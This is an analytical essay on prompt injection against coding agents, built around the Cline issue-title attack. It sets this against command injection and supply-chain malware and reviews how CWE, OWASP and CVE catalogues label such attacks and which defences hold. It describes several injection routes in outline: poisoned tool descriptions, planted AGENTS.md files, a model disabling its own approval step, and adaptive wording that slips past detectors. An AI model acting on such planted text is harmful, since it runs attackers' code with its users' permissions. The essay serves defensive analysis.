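Both attacks exploit a workflow that inserts outside text directly into a shell command or a prompt, but keeping that text separate helps only against command injection. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* advises developers never to insert titles directly into a workflow's shell commands. A workflow can instead pass the title to the shell as the value of a variable, and a correctly written command then prints the title without running any of it. Snyk gives similar advice about prompts and compares the Cline workflow to SQL injection. But a triage agent has to read the issue, so if the workflow left the title out of the prompt, Claude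 would fetch it with a tool and the same words would still enter the context.

The rest of the attack chain depends little on the model, as a case from December 2025 shows. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a test workflow in Angular, Google's toolkit for building websites, that pasted the name of a branch into a shell command. As with Cline, the workflow's token could only read code, and it had no secrets worth stealing. Khan put a command in a branch name and used it to poison the cache. The next day, a scheduled workflow restored the poisoned packages, and Khan received the access token of one of Angular's automated accounts. Khan did this on Angular's real repository but only described the remaining steps towards changing Angular itself. Google paid a reward of $31,337. Khan did not test the cache technique on Cline, but it had worked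 on Angular a few weeks earlier, after an ordinary command injection.

The Nx attacker didn't need a cache because the temporary GitHub token could start the publishing workflow. How far an attacker gets after the first step depends more on the workflow's permissions than on whether a shell or a model interpreted the title.

Attackers also use more than one class of attack. Bargury found that glthub-actions had tried a command injection through a branch name on a New Relic test repository the day before opening the Cline issue. InfoQ (2026) describes a later campaign that used a branch name against a Microsoft project and a file name against a DataDog one. According to Upwind, that campaign also changed a CLAUDE.md file, which contains agent instructions and was read by an AI reviewer. A project that checks its workflows for either prompt injection or command injection should check for both.

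### The promptware kill chain

In January 2026, shortly before the attack on Cline, Brodt and colleagues argued that prompt injection has become the first stage of a longer attack. They call the malicious input promptware and treat it as a new class of malware. Their model adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin devised to divide network attacks into stages that a defender can interrupt. The model had five stages in the first version of the paper and has seven in the revised version. The table shows how the seven stages apply to the Cline attack, which was too recent to be among the paper's cases.

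| Stage | What happens | In the Cline attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | The issue title |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would refuse | Perhaps the false tool error, though Claude was already allowed to run commands |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out for the attacker what it can reach | None |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory or stored documents and affects later sessions | None through the model; the poisoned cache held ordinary code |
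| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads through the model to other users, agents or programs | None through the model; the attacker's code spread through the cache |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, commits fraud or runs code | Claude ran the attacker's code |

An attack can skip stages, but command and control requires persistence, since the instruction to keep checking for orders has to survive somewhere.

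Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In the paper's tables, 22 attacks reached at least four stages, of which 13 reached four and nine reached five. None reached six. The 22 include none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026. The paper's abstract gives the total as 21, and its introduction gives 15, which covers only 2025 and 2026.

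The rise is real within this collection, but it is weaker evidence about attackers than the paper implies. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish longer chains once the short ones are familiar. The paper also counts stages generously. It credits 33 of the 36 cases with privilege escalation, sometimes only because the attacker's text told the model to ignore its instructions. A malicious email that sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it can count as persistence. A case is almost always credited with access, escalation and an objective, so it needs only one more stage to reach four.

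The number of stages also doesn't reliably indicate how harmful an attack is. According to the table above, Cline's attacker used two or three stages of promptware but may have gained the ability to publish software to millions of developers.

### Whether prompt injection is now malware

The best argument for merging the two categories comes from attacks carried out entirely through text. Morris II, an experimental worm from 2024, was an email whose text made AI assistants copy it into the messages they wrote, so it spread from one mailbox to another. Although its payload was a prompt, calling it malware seems reasonable because it replicated and stole data as a conventional worm might, and "prompt injection" describes only how it got in.

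Prompt injection is still different from supply-chain malware. Morris II needs a model to spread, while the date library in the invoice project steals credentials whether or not a model is present. Brodt and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude ordinary software exploits from promptware. They also write that running code on a victim's machine "may start a new kill chain" unrelated to the first. In several of their cases, a prompt injection led an agent to run ordinary malware, which then handled persistence and remote control by itself.

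That describes Cline well. When Claude ran the install command, the promptware ended and a conventional attack on a build system began. The kill chain therefore places prompt injection within a longer attack and still distinguishes prompts from code. It only broadens the word "malware" to include prompts as well as programs.

The supply-chain attack could also have led to another prompt injection. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who observed that if an attacker can send prompts to an installed OpenClaw, the agent itself serves as the malware. An incident report would then need to list prompt injection a second time, after the supply-chain attack.

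The practical advice in the promptware argument is sounder than its counting. In a February essay, Brodt and colleagues propose a defence that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarizes as assuming the attacker will get in and breaking the chain afterwards. Cline could have done this with little effort by keeping the release workflow from using the shared cache, which would have worked whatever the issue title contained.

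Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* argues that the paper relies too much on the comparison with malware and says too little about the design of the surrounding system. This criticism is partly unfair, because the paper assesses about twenty kinds of defence, including sandboxes and limits on tools. But those defences mostly concern the agent and the data it uses. None covers build caches or publishing tokens, where Cline had several chances to stop the attack after Claude had run the command.

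## How official catalogues label these attacks

Each step of the Cline attack needed its own label, and security teams usually take their labels from public catalogues. Five of these catalogues matter for coding agents. They were written for different purposes, so the same attack can correctly be labelled a prompt injection in one, a supply-chain problem in another and a command injection in a third.

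### Weaknesses, techniques and risks

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains three catalogues. CWE lists the kinds of mistake that programmers and designers make, ATLAS lists the things attackers do to AI systems, and CVE lists individual vulnerabilities. The company whose product has the flaw often writes the CVE record, which usually includes a CWE number for the kind of mistake behind it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, ranks the risks that developers should plan for. NIST, the US standards agency, published its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, in 2025 to give people in the field a shared vocabulary. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as separate classes.

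| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Basis for sorting | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | A kind of mistake | Weakness | What should the programmer fix? |
| CVE | One vulnerability in one product | None of its own; it borrows CWE's | Do I need to update? |
| OWASP's Top 10 lists | A danger to an application | Risk | What should we plan for? |
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Technique | What happened, step by step? |
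| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack | The attacker's goals and means, and the stage attacked | What should we call this? |

Catalogues of attack techniques and catalogues of weaknesses can classify malicious MCP servers differently. The vendor GLACIS (2026) reports that version 5.4.0 of ATLAS, from February 2026, has 84 techniques, including a new one called "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". Judging by its name, that technique could cover both Invariant's addition tool, which had a poisoned description, and postmark-mcp, which had an honest description but malicious code. In both cases the attacker offers a harmful tool to other people's agents. A catalogue of weaknesses has to separate them because only the addition tool depends on how an application builds its prompt.

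### Why CWE places prompt injection under command injection

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. This is close to Willison's definition. But the entry is a child of CWE-77, whose short name is "command injection", so anyone who follows the hierarchy will conclude that prompt injection is a kind of command injection.

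Prompt injection falls under CWE-77 because that entry defines "command" broadly. It covers any command language, including database queries, while CWE-78 covers only operating system commands. The flaw in the invoice converter, where a shell runs part of a file's name, is CWE-78. Prompt injection and shell injection are therefore separate subtypes of CWE-77.

MITRE's first example shows what they have in common. A program prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, inserting two numbers supplied by the user. The user adds a sentence after the second number and gets pirate verse about a parrot along with the explanation. MITRE writes that the prompt "effectively acts as a command to the chatbot component". This seems to be an accurate description of the programmer's mistake.

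It is less useful for fixing the problem. MITRE rates sanitizing the user's input as highly effective, and in the example it is, because the program can reject anything that isn't a CWE number. An agent that reads bug reports can't do this, since a bug report may contain almost any sentence. In a second example, MITRE adds an instruction to the system prompt not to reveal a secret token and calls the risk "significantly mitigated". It then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is much better advice. OWASP is more pessimistic. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP begins its current guidance on preventing prompt injection by admitting that no reliable method exists.

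### The note about indirect injection

According to a note in CWE-1427, people who assign CWE numbers to vulnerabilities should make sure that the mistake happened while the product was generating the prompt. A different weakness may be the root cause if the main concern is jailbreaking, or if the prompt was built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, in the note's words "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

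The mapping note in MITRE's prompt injection entry directs some cases of indirect injection elsewhere without naming a better entry. This is a problem because indirect injection is the form that matters most for coding agents. The note also seems to conflict with the rest of the entry, where MITRE warns about outside sources such as Wikipedia and cites the paper by Greshake and colleagues that introduced indirect injection.

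The note makes more sense if CWE-1427 is a weakness and prompt injection is an attack. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". The attack can succeed because a product assembled its prompt badly or because it trusted the wrong source. Microsoft's Azure DevOps server assembled its prompt text badly when one of its tools returned text without the usual markers. Codex arguably trusted the wrong source when it accepted an AGENTS.md file that a malicious library had just written.

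But the two mistakes are hard to separate in current models, which enforce no boundary inside a prompt, however carefully a developer assembles it. The people who issue CVE records mostly seem to disregard the note. Vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists vulnerabilities with that label, and eight of its ten most recent records involve text that an attacker plants for somebody else's agent to read. One concerns OpenHuman, a desktop agent that copied tool descriptions from MCP servers into its model's context. Its injection detector checked only user messages, so it missed poisoned descriptions.

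### OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August and again ranked prompt injection first. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) summarizes the entry as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This is the wide usage, which requires no trusted prompt and no victim other than the application's owner.

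Jailbreaking fits this wording easily. The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, explicitly calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes the two as different techniques. MITRE cites both pages in CWE-1427, though the entry's mapping note is closer to IBM's view.

OWASP ranks supply chain fourth. The entry mostly covers parts of an AI system, such as training data, base models, and adapters (small downloadable add-ons that change a model's behaviour). It also includes an attack on ordinary packages, which HackerDNA describes. Coding assistants sometimes invent plausible package names, and attackers register those names in advance for malicious packages. OWASP calls this slopsquatting. It isn't prompt injection, because no attacker's text causes the model's initial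 error. Once the agent installs the package, the attack works like the one on the date library in the invoice project.

Improper output handling, in tenth place, means failing to check a model's output before another component uses it. One of HackerDNA's examples is a program that runs a shell command containing an argument written by a model. The invoice converter fits this category because the model copied the hostile file name into the argument. A CWE analyst would label the same flaw CWE-78, without mentioning the model. Both labels are accurate, and the server's author would fix the same line of code under either one.

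According to Respan, OWASP puts the checking of text that enters the model under prompt injection, and the unsafe use of text that leaves it under improper output handling. This division is useful for attacks that chain the two. If a bug report leads the model to write a malicious argument, and a server then runs it without checking it, the attack falls under both entries, and a developer can see that there are two problems.

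### Two odd examples in OWASP's agentic list

OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025. Respan explains that the older list covers a model used as a component, while the newer one covers a model that acts through tools and memory. The post announcing the newer list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, illustrates most of the ten risks with known incidents.

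| Risk | Example in the post | Label by the three sorting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt led an AI assistant to leak data | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | Malicious code, delivered through the supply chain |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The GitHub MCP demonstration | Prompt injection |

The GitHub example is hard to justify as a supply-chain attack and has much more in common with EchoLeak. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that MCP systems showed how easily attackers could poison components while an agent is running, but nobody poisoned GitHub's server. It returned a public issue exactly as a stranger had written it. The example fits the supply-chain category only if all text that reaches an agent through a third party's tool counts as part of its supply chain, and by that definition most indirect prompt injections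 would be supply-chain attacks.

Amazon Q is the better example of a supply-chain attack, since the destructive prompt arrived in an official release. The post lists it under agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". That label describes what the attacker wanted, but a syntax error stopped the prompt from reaching an agent.

OWASP's categories overlap by design, and a post with one example per risk can't show every risk that an incident illustrates. Supply chain describes how an attack arrives, goal hijack describes what happens to the agent, and unexpected code execution, another of the ten risks, describes what the attacker gets. The Cline attack would fit all three. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, because a developer who considers every entry will still find the problem. But it makes the categories a poor basis for counting incidents, since one person might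 list the same incident under several categories and another under only one.

### What CVE records say about coding agents

A CVE record has a field for the weakness and can also name an attack pattern as the impact. The weakness and the attack pattern often belong to different classes, as in some records in GCVE's *CWE-1427*. The table also includes one MCP server record with a different weakness label.

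| Record and product | What the attacker does | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-36730, the Windsurf editor | Puts instructions in a file's name | CWE-1427 | The agent follows them |
| CVE-2025-64320, Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes extension | Not described | CWE-1427 | Code injection |
| CVE-2026-18733, Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Gets the agent to run shell commands without asking the user | CWE-1427 | Command injection |
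| CVE-2026-15077, GitLab | Plants content for an AI code reviewer | CWE-1427 | Access to other projects' information |
| CVE-2025-68144, mcp-server-git | Gets the agent to pass git an option in place of a branch name | Argument injection | Overwritten files |

In the Windsurf flaw, as in the invoice converter, the attacker's text is a file name. But Windsurf added the name to the user's prompt, where the model treated it as an instruction, so CWE-1427 is the right label.

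Amazon's record is harder to classify. The shell tool in Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, normally asks a person to approve each command. But the model could set a parameter that turned this approval off, so a crafted prompt could make it run a command without asking. Amazon lists prompt injection as the weakness and command injection as the impact, while vuln.today tags the same record "Authentication Bypass". Each label describes part of the attack. But a programmer looking for command injection in the usual sense would find nothing wrong, because a shell tool is supposed to run whole commands. The flaw Amazon could repair was that the model could turn off its own approval step.

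The mcp-server-git record correctly omits prompt injection because the server builds no prompts, although a stranger would normally need prompt injection to carry out the attack. The label depends on which product the record covers. If the agent that read the stranger's text also got a record for its part in the attack, that record could reasonably list CWE-1427.

Studies of agents' code produce similar labels. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for flaws in an agent's code and then tries to trigger each one through a realistic conversation with the agent. The tool confirmed 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents, including Cline and Aider. Twelve have CVE numbers, including CVE-2026-10175. Lv and colleagues sort the flaws into categories such as code injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and server-side request forgery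 (making a program fetch an address of the attacker's choice). Although a prompt triggers the attack in their tests, these categories describe the flaw in the code that the prompt reaches. In one example, Aider passes one model's plan to a second model with a check switched off, which they label CWE-693, a failure of a protection mechanism.

Summaries can be even less precise. GLACIS describes CVE-2025-54135 and CVE-2025-54136, two flaws in the Cursor editor, as "MCP supply-chain prompt injection" that allowed arbitrary command execution. This description combines all three classes, and readers can't tell from it which of them Cursor had to fix.

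### Counting prompt injections

CWE-1427 has few records. GCVE listed 19 on 15 October 2026, and vuln.today listed 17 on 23 November. By comparison, GitLab alone issued 312 CVE records of all kinds in the 180 days before GCVE's count.

The later total is smaller, a sign that neither list is complete. Nine of vuln.today's ten most recent records are missing from GCVE's list. Six of those nine came out on or after 15 October, but the other three are older, including flaws in the Eclipse Theia editor and in the medical imaging program nnU-Net. The nnU-Net flaw is nearly the same as Cline's, in that a workflow pasted the text of each new issue into a prompt for Claude. vuln.today also lacks the July GitLab flaw in the table above. Together, the two lists contain at least 28 different records.

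At least one of the 28, CVE-2026-106020, has nothing to do with language models. It concerns a Johnson Controls installer that can load an attacker's file in place of the real one because of the order in which it searches folders. Its label is most likely a typing error, since CWE-427 is the entry for search-path flaws. One such error makes up almost 6% of a list of 17.

CVE-2026-4399, a vulnerability in a customer chatbot called Millie, is a more debatable case. Users could phrase questions so that the chatbot gave prohibited answers and did unrelated tasks. Part of this is direct prompt injection, because users got around the developer's limits on the chatbot's topics. But according to the record, they could also evade restrictions from the model's training, which is jailbreaking, and MITRE suggests in a note that jailbreaking may need another label.

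Companies also differ in how they divide flaws into records. Salesforce published at least four of GCVE's 19 records within about 15 minutes on 4 November 2025, for two related products. Another company might have issued one or two records instead.

These problems can inflate a count, but the missing cases are probably more important. Invariant found no flaw in the code of GitHub's server, so there was no faulty version for a CVE record to name. The Hacker News had also found no record for the Azure DevOps attack in July. The database lists flaws like those in mcp-server-git under other weaknesses. A CVE record counts a vulnerability, regardless of how many people attackers have used it against. None of vuln.today's 17 was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

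OWASP faced a related problem in ranking its 2026 risks. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. This time, Respan reports, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's headline was *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

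The project's leaders attribute the low count to good defences, since failed attacks seldom produce public reports. That may be part of the reason, but labelling is another plausible cause. Someone who classifies incidents from their descriptions can't recognize a prompt injection if the report mentions only the command that ran. The count alone is therefore weak evidence either that prompt injection is rare or that defences work.

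Anyone who wants a better number would need to search the descriptions as well as the weakness field, include command, code and argument injection in products that use a model, and then read each record. Reading the few records under CWE-1427 itself would take an afternoon. The wider search would take much longer and would still miss attacks that never got a record.

### The case for labelling by consequence

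There is a good argument for labelling prompt injection as command injection, even though it makes the attacks hard to count. Most people read a CVE record to decide how quickly to install an update, so they care more that an attacker can run commands on a developer's machine than whether a model or a shell misinterpreted the text first. Security teams also already know how to rank command injection.

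Developers can often fix the consequence of an attack even when they can't fix its cause. Amazon could not stop models from following planted instructions, but it could update its shell tool to close this way around the approval step. OWASP reasons similarly about excessive agency, its term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs. The entry rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and it covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave. Michael Bargury, who investigated the Cline attack, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that the work is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

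The argument works well for deciding what to patch, but it is a poor guide to what to build. A team that sees five command injections in its agent may look for five unescaped strings and miss the common cause, which is that untrusted text reaches a model with shell access. It could fix all five and get a sixth the next time someone adds a tool. MITRE also intends CWE numbers to identify root causes, so using one to record a consequence defeats its purpose.

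A record can include both labels. MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 include a library that let a prompt injection run Python code, which MITRE labels as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94, the entry for code injection. Amazon's record similarly lists prompt injection as the weakness and command injection as the impact. With a second weakness label for the faulty approval step, other toolmakers would have known what to look for in their own code.

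## What the attacks share and which defences stop which

Amazon's CVE record for its shell tool has one label for the cause of the attack and another for its result. The three sorting questions are about mechanism and repair instead, so all the cases are classified on the same basis. Where an attack had several steps, the table lists the main ones in separate rows.

| Case | What first interprets the payload? | Would it work without the model? | What repair closes the hole? | Kind of attack |
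|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue that exposed private repositories | The model | No | No single patch; a narrower token | Prompt injection |
| Hidden comment in Azure DevOps | The model | No | No single patch; markers make it harder | Prompt injection |
| Fake errors in Sentry | The model | Perhaps, if a developer trusted the advice | No single patch | Prompt injection |
| Nx pull request title, Angular branch name | A shell | Yes | Keep the text out of the shell command | Command injection |
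| Nx packages | The program that runs install scripts | Yes | Remove the releases, replace credentials | Supply-chain malware |
| Plugin4Shell | Git, which picks the wrong code | Yes | Check the hash after downloading | Supply-chain flaw |
| mcp-remote | PowerShell | Yes | Update mcp-remote | Command injection |
| mcp-server-git | Git | Yes, if a person passes the same argument | Check the argument | Argument injection, usually after a prompt injection |
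| Start commands in Letta and LangFlow | The program that starts MCP servers | Yes | Limit who can write the command | Closest to command injection |
| Web page that changed Windsurf's configuration | The model | No | Ask the user before a new server starts | Prompt injection |
| Poisoned tool description | The model | No | Disconnect the server | Prompt injection |
| postmark-mcp | The program that runs the server | Yes | Remove the package, replace credentials | Supply-chain malware |
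| Amazon Q | The editor that runs the extension | Not as written, but the code could have deleted files itself | Remove the release, revoke the token | Supply-chain malware |
| NVIDIA's malicious library | The build that runs it | Yes | Remove the library | Supply-chain malware |
| AGENTS.md file that the library wrote | The model | No | Restore and protect the file | Prompt injection |
| Skill with an invisible line | The model | No | Remove the skill | Prompt injection, delivered by a supply chain |
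| 0DIN's repository | A shell | Yes | Take down the repository, replace credentials | Supply-chain malware |
| Forged maintainer's comment | The model | No | No single patch; track where each fact came from | Prompt injection, slightly extended |
| Cline issue title | The model | No | No shell for the triage agent | Prompt injection |
| Cline 2.3.0 | The program that runs install scripts | Yes | Withdraw the release, delete the token | Supply-chain attack |

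The model comes first in nine of the twenty rows. In those rows, the fix either removes the attacker's text or limits what the agent can do after reading it, because nobody can patch the model's misreading.

The questions distinguish the attacks well but don't explain why the same developer is exposed to all of them. Researchers have suggested several shared causes.

### Text that becomes an instruction

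Brodt and colleagues give almost the same root cause for four kinds of injection. SQL and script injection come from failing to separate code from data, command injection from failing to separate shell commands from their arguments, and prompt injection from failing to separate instructions from user input.

This explains most of the injection rows in the table. A shell ran part of the Nx title, PowerShell ran part of a web address, Claude acted on a bug report, and in the mcp-server-git case, git parsed a supposed branch name as an option. The forged comment fits less well, since the attacker's text was mainly mistaken for a trusted fact.

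The idea that these attacks get data treated as code does not fit malware that the victim chose to install, because a package is code that people install to run. npm correctly treated the Nx install script as code, and the mistake was about who had written it. Brodt and colleagues' comparison has no column for supply-chain malware, and it would be hard to add one. Updating a package arguably turns a version number into running code, but so does every honest update. A script in 0DIN's repository did run a text record as a command, but the attacker had written the script to do that.

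### Tool data that nobody checked

According to He and colleagues, prompt injection, tool poisoning and ordinary flaws in MCP software share a root cause, "insufficient validation of data flowing through MCP's tool interfaces". They attribute 18 of the 24 flaws they studied to weak input validation. Shi and colleagues similarly found that untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation in 81% of the 53 server flaws they studied.

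Checks on the data fixed both mcp-remote and mcp-server-git. But GitHub's server had no malformed data to reject, because the attacker's issue looked like an ordinary request.

The explanation does not cover supply-chain malware either, and He and colleagues don't claim that it does. The model gave postmark-mcp valid arguments, and the server's own code then added the extra recipient. The Nx malware did not pass through a tool interface.

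### Outside content with the developer's permissions

"The agent already has the permissions it needs," says Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. An attacker only has to get the agent to use them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning that an agent can act on a file or service just by naming it, no matter who suggested the name.

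This explanation covers more of the attacks in the table than the other two do. The owner's token gave access to the private repositories, and the developer's account let the Nx malware read credentials. postmark-mcp could copy email because its users had trusted it to send email. In the Cline attack, the permissions belonged to a workflow rather than a person, but they enabled the attack in the same way.

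The attacks don't all need an agent, though. The Nx malware and mcp-remote's flaw both used the developer's permissions without any help from a model. It is more accurate to say that something an outsider supplied acts with permissions the outsider doesn't have. That is true of nearly every row, but also of most attacks on personal computers since long before language models, so it is too general to identify which line of code to change. It also doesn't cover the forged email, where the only harm was a wrong answer about who had sent a message.

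Prompt injection and command injection share a cause, and all three classes of attack do so much damage because of the agent's permissions. Preventing an attack requires a defence against its particular cause, but limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage from any attack that succeeds.

### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the best-known argument against treating prompt injection like older injection attacks. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally effective fix.

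If the invoice program has a search box for customers' names, its programmer might build each database query by pasting the name between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark then ends the name early, and the database reads whatever follows it as part of the query. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately as a value, so the database searches for everything the visitor typed as a name, and none of it can change the query.

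David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in an SQL query. The developer can surround the CV with markers, but the model receives the markers, the CV and the recruiter's question as one sequence of tokens. Training and detection add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

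That claim is about guarantees. Models still differ widely in how easy they are to fool, as the results from 2026 show. The claim also doesn't imply that SQL injection is the milder attack. Brodt and colleagues say the comparison understates prompt injection because SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, but David C notes that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server. The damage from either attack depends on what the attacked program is allowed to do.

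David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed by making it check whether the person behind a request is entitled to what they are asking for. A file server can do this if it knows who sent each request. But when a model has read both a developer's request and a stranger's bug report, nothing in the tool call it produces reliably shows which of them prompted it.

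The practical advice is to assume that anyone who can write into the context can use the agent's tools, and to choose the tools accordingly. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude would have lost access to the private repositories as soon as it read the stranger's issue. It could still have proposed a fix, because strangers can open pull requests on public projects. The order in which the agent reads things matters, though, because private files read before the issue would already be in its context, and a pull request could still leak them.

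### Which defence addresses which class

| Defence | Prompt injection | Supply-chain malware | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments, input checks and patches | Close a tool flaw that an injection might use | No effect | Stop it |
| Pinning, signing and code review | Help only if someone also reviews the text | Stop many altered releases | A pin may preserve the flaw |
| Model training and detectors | Make success less likely | Help if the agent inspects packages | May stop the call that reaches the flaw |
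| Designs that restrict untrusted text | Limit what the text can cause | Little effect | May block a dangerous argument |
| Sandboxes, narrow credentials and network limits | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage if the flawed program is inside |

Of the three attacks, only command injection has a fix as good as the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by keeping data separate from code. The fix to the invoice converter likewise keeps the file name separate from the command, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

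A filter is a weaker defence, as Shi and colleagues show with Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to text. Its tool checked only that the web address was not empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from inside the server's own network. This is request forgery rather than command injection, but the server makes the same kind of mistake. A contributor added a filter that allowed only web addresses and blocked private ones. A user then pointed out that every known way to bypass the code the filter was based on also worked on the filter. Anyone patching a tool should check whether the patch makes misreading impossible or only blocks known bad inputs.

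### Pinning, signing and review

A lockfile with a hash would keep the malicious release of the date library out of routine installs. But the old version caused the invoice program's crash, so the agent had a good reason to change the pin. The new pin would then have locked later installs to the malicious release.

A signed build record, which the malicious Nx releases lacked, might help at that point if the installer required one. But an attacker who had taken over the project's build system could produce a valid record. A reviewer who compared the two versions would find the new install script with or without a valid record.

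All this works best when a clean version exists. OX Security studied 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of the MCP servers (presumably of those OX flagged) were malicious in the first version OX saw, so there was no clean version to pin. For 67%, the code ran on the publisher's own computers, where nobody outside could verify it.

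Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two risks in any outside resource, that it may run harmful code and that its text may steer the model. Anthropic writes that pinning, signatures and source review address the code but not the text. For example, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a README that contains malicious instructions.

A person who reviews a SKILL.md file may well spot a request for SSH keys. Hashes can protect text as well as code, as with Invariant's pinned tool descriptions, and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) proposes lockfiles for the files that define an agent. Neither review nor hashing applies to a bug report that a stranger has just written.

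The text also accounts for much of the danger in OX's data. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, and code that ran at installation or import appeared in 16%. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

### Training and detectors against an attacker who adapts

Developers usually test prompt-injection defences on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could see how the defended system responded and change their text. The attackers included more than 500 people in an online competition, as well as programs that searched for better wording. Published results for most of the defences had originally put the attacker's success rate near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against these adaptive attacks.

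The defences included spotlighting, the marking technique that was missing from one of Microsoft's Azure DevOps tools. Spotlighting and a similar method let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search got past three detectors in over 90% of cases and a fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. One successful text presented deleting a file as company policy on rescheduling meetings, which is hard for a detector to flag without also flagging real policies.

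Maloyan and Namiot quote this work but change the results. They give 89% for PIGuard, and their table includes two systems that were not among the 12.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them see the detectors' confidence scores. A real attacker would often have less. Several of the defences also protected models that are now old. The results are still a good reason to distrust any figure measured against a fixed list of attacks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same pattern on a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The PIGuard detector reduced the success rate of standard attacks from under 10% to zero, but adaptive attacks brought it back up to 8.2%. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection.

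Adding a warning to the prompt is much less burdensome. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) found that malicious skills succeeded 36% of the time in tests on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. A security policy written for this kind of attack reduced that to 23%, with no loss of useful work. Such a policy is worth including but is not a reliable defence on its own.

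### Results for current models

Training has improved much more than these older results might suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures from November 2025, when attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding test 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. By June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) had reported attack success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tests, which allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. Attacks clearly succeed less often now, but the tests may differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

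How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. Later models have closed much of that gap. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

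Not every developer uses one of these models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested old and new models from several companies and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

Even the systems with the best scores may fail against a specialist attacker. Willison (2026) describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, where software approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time.

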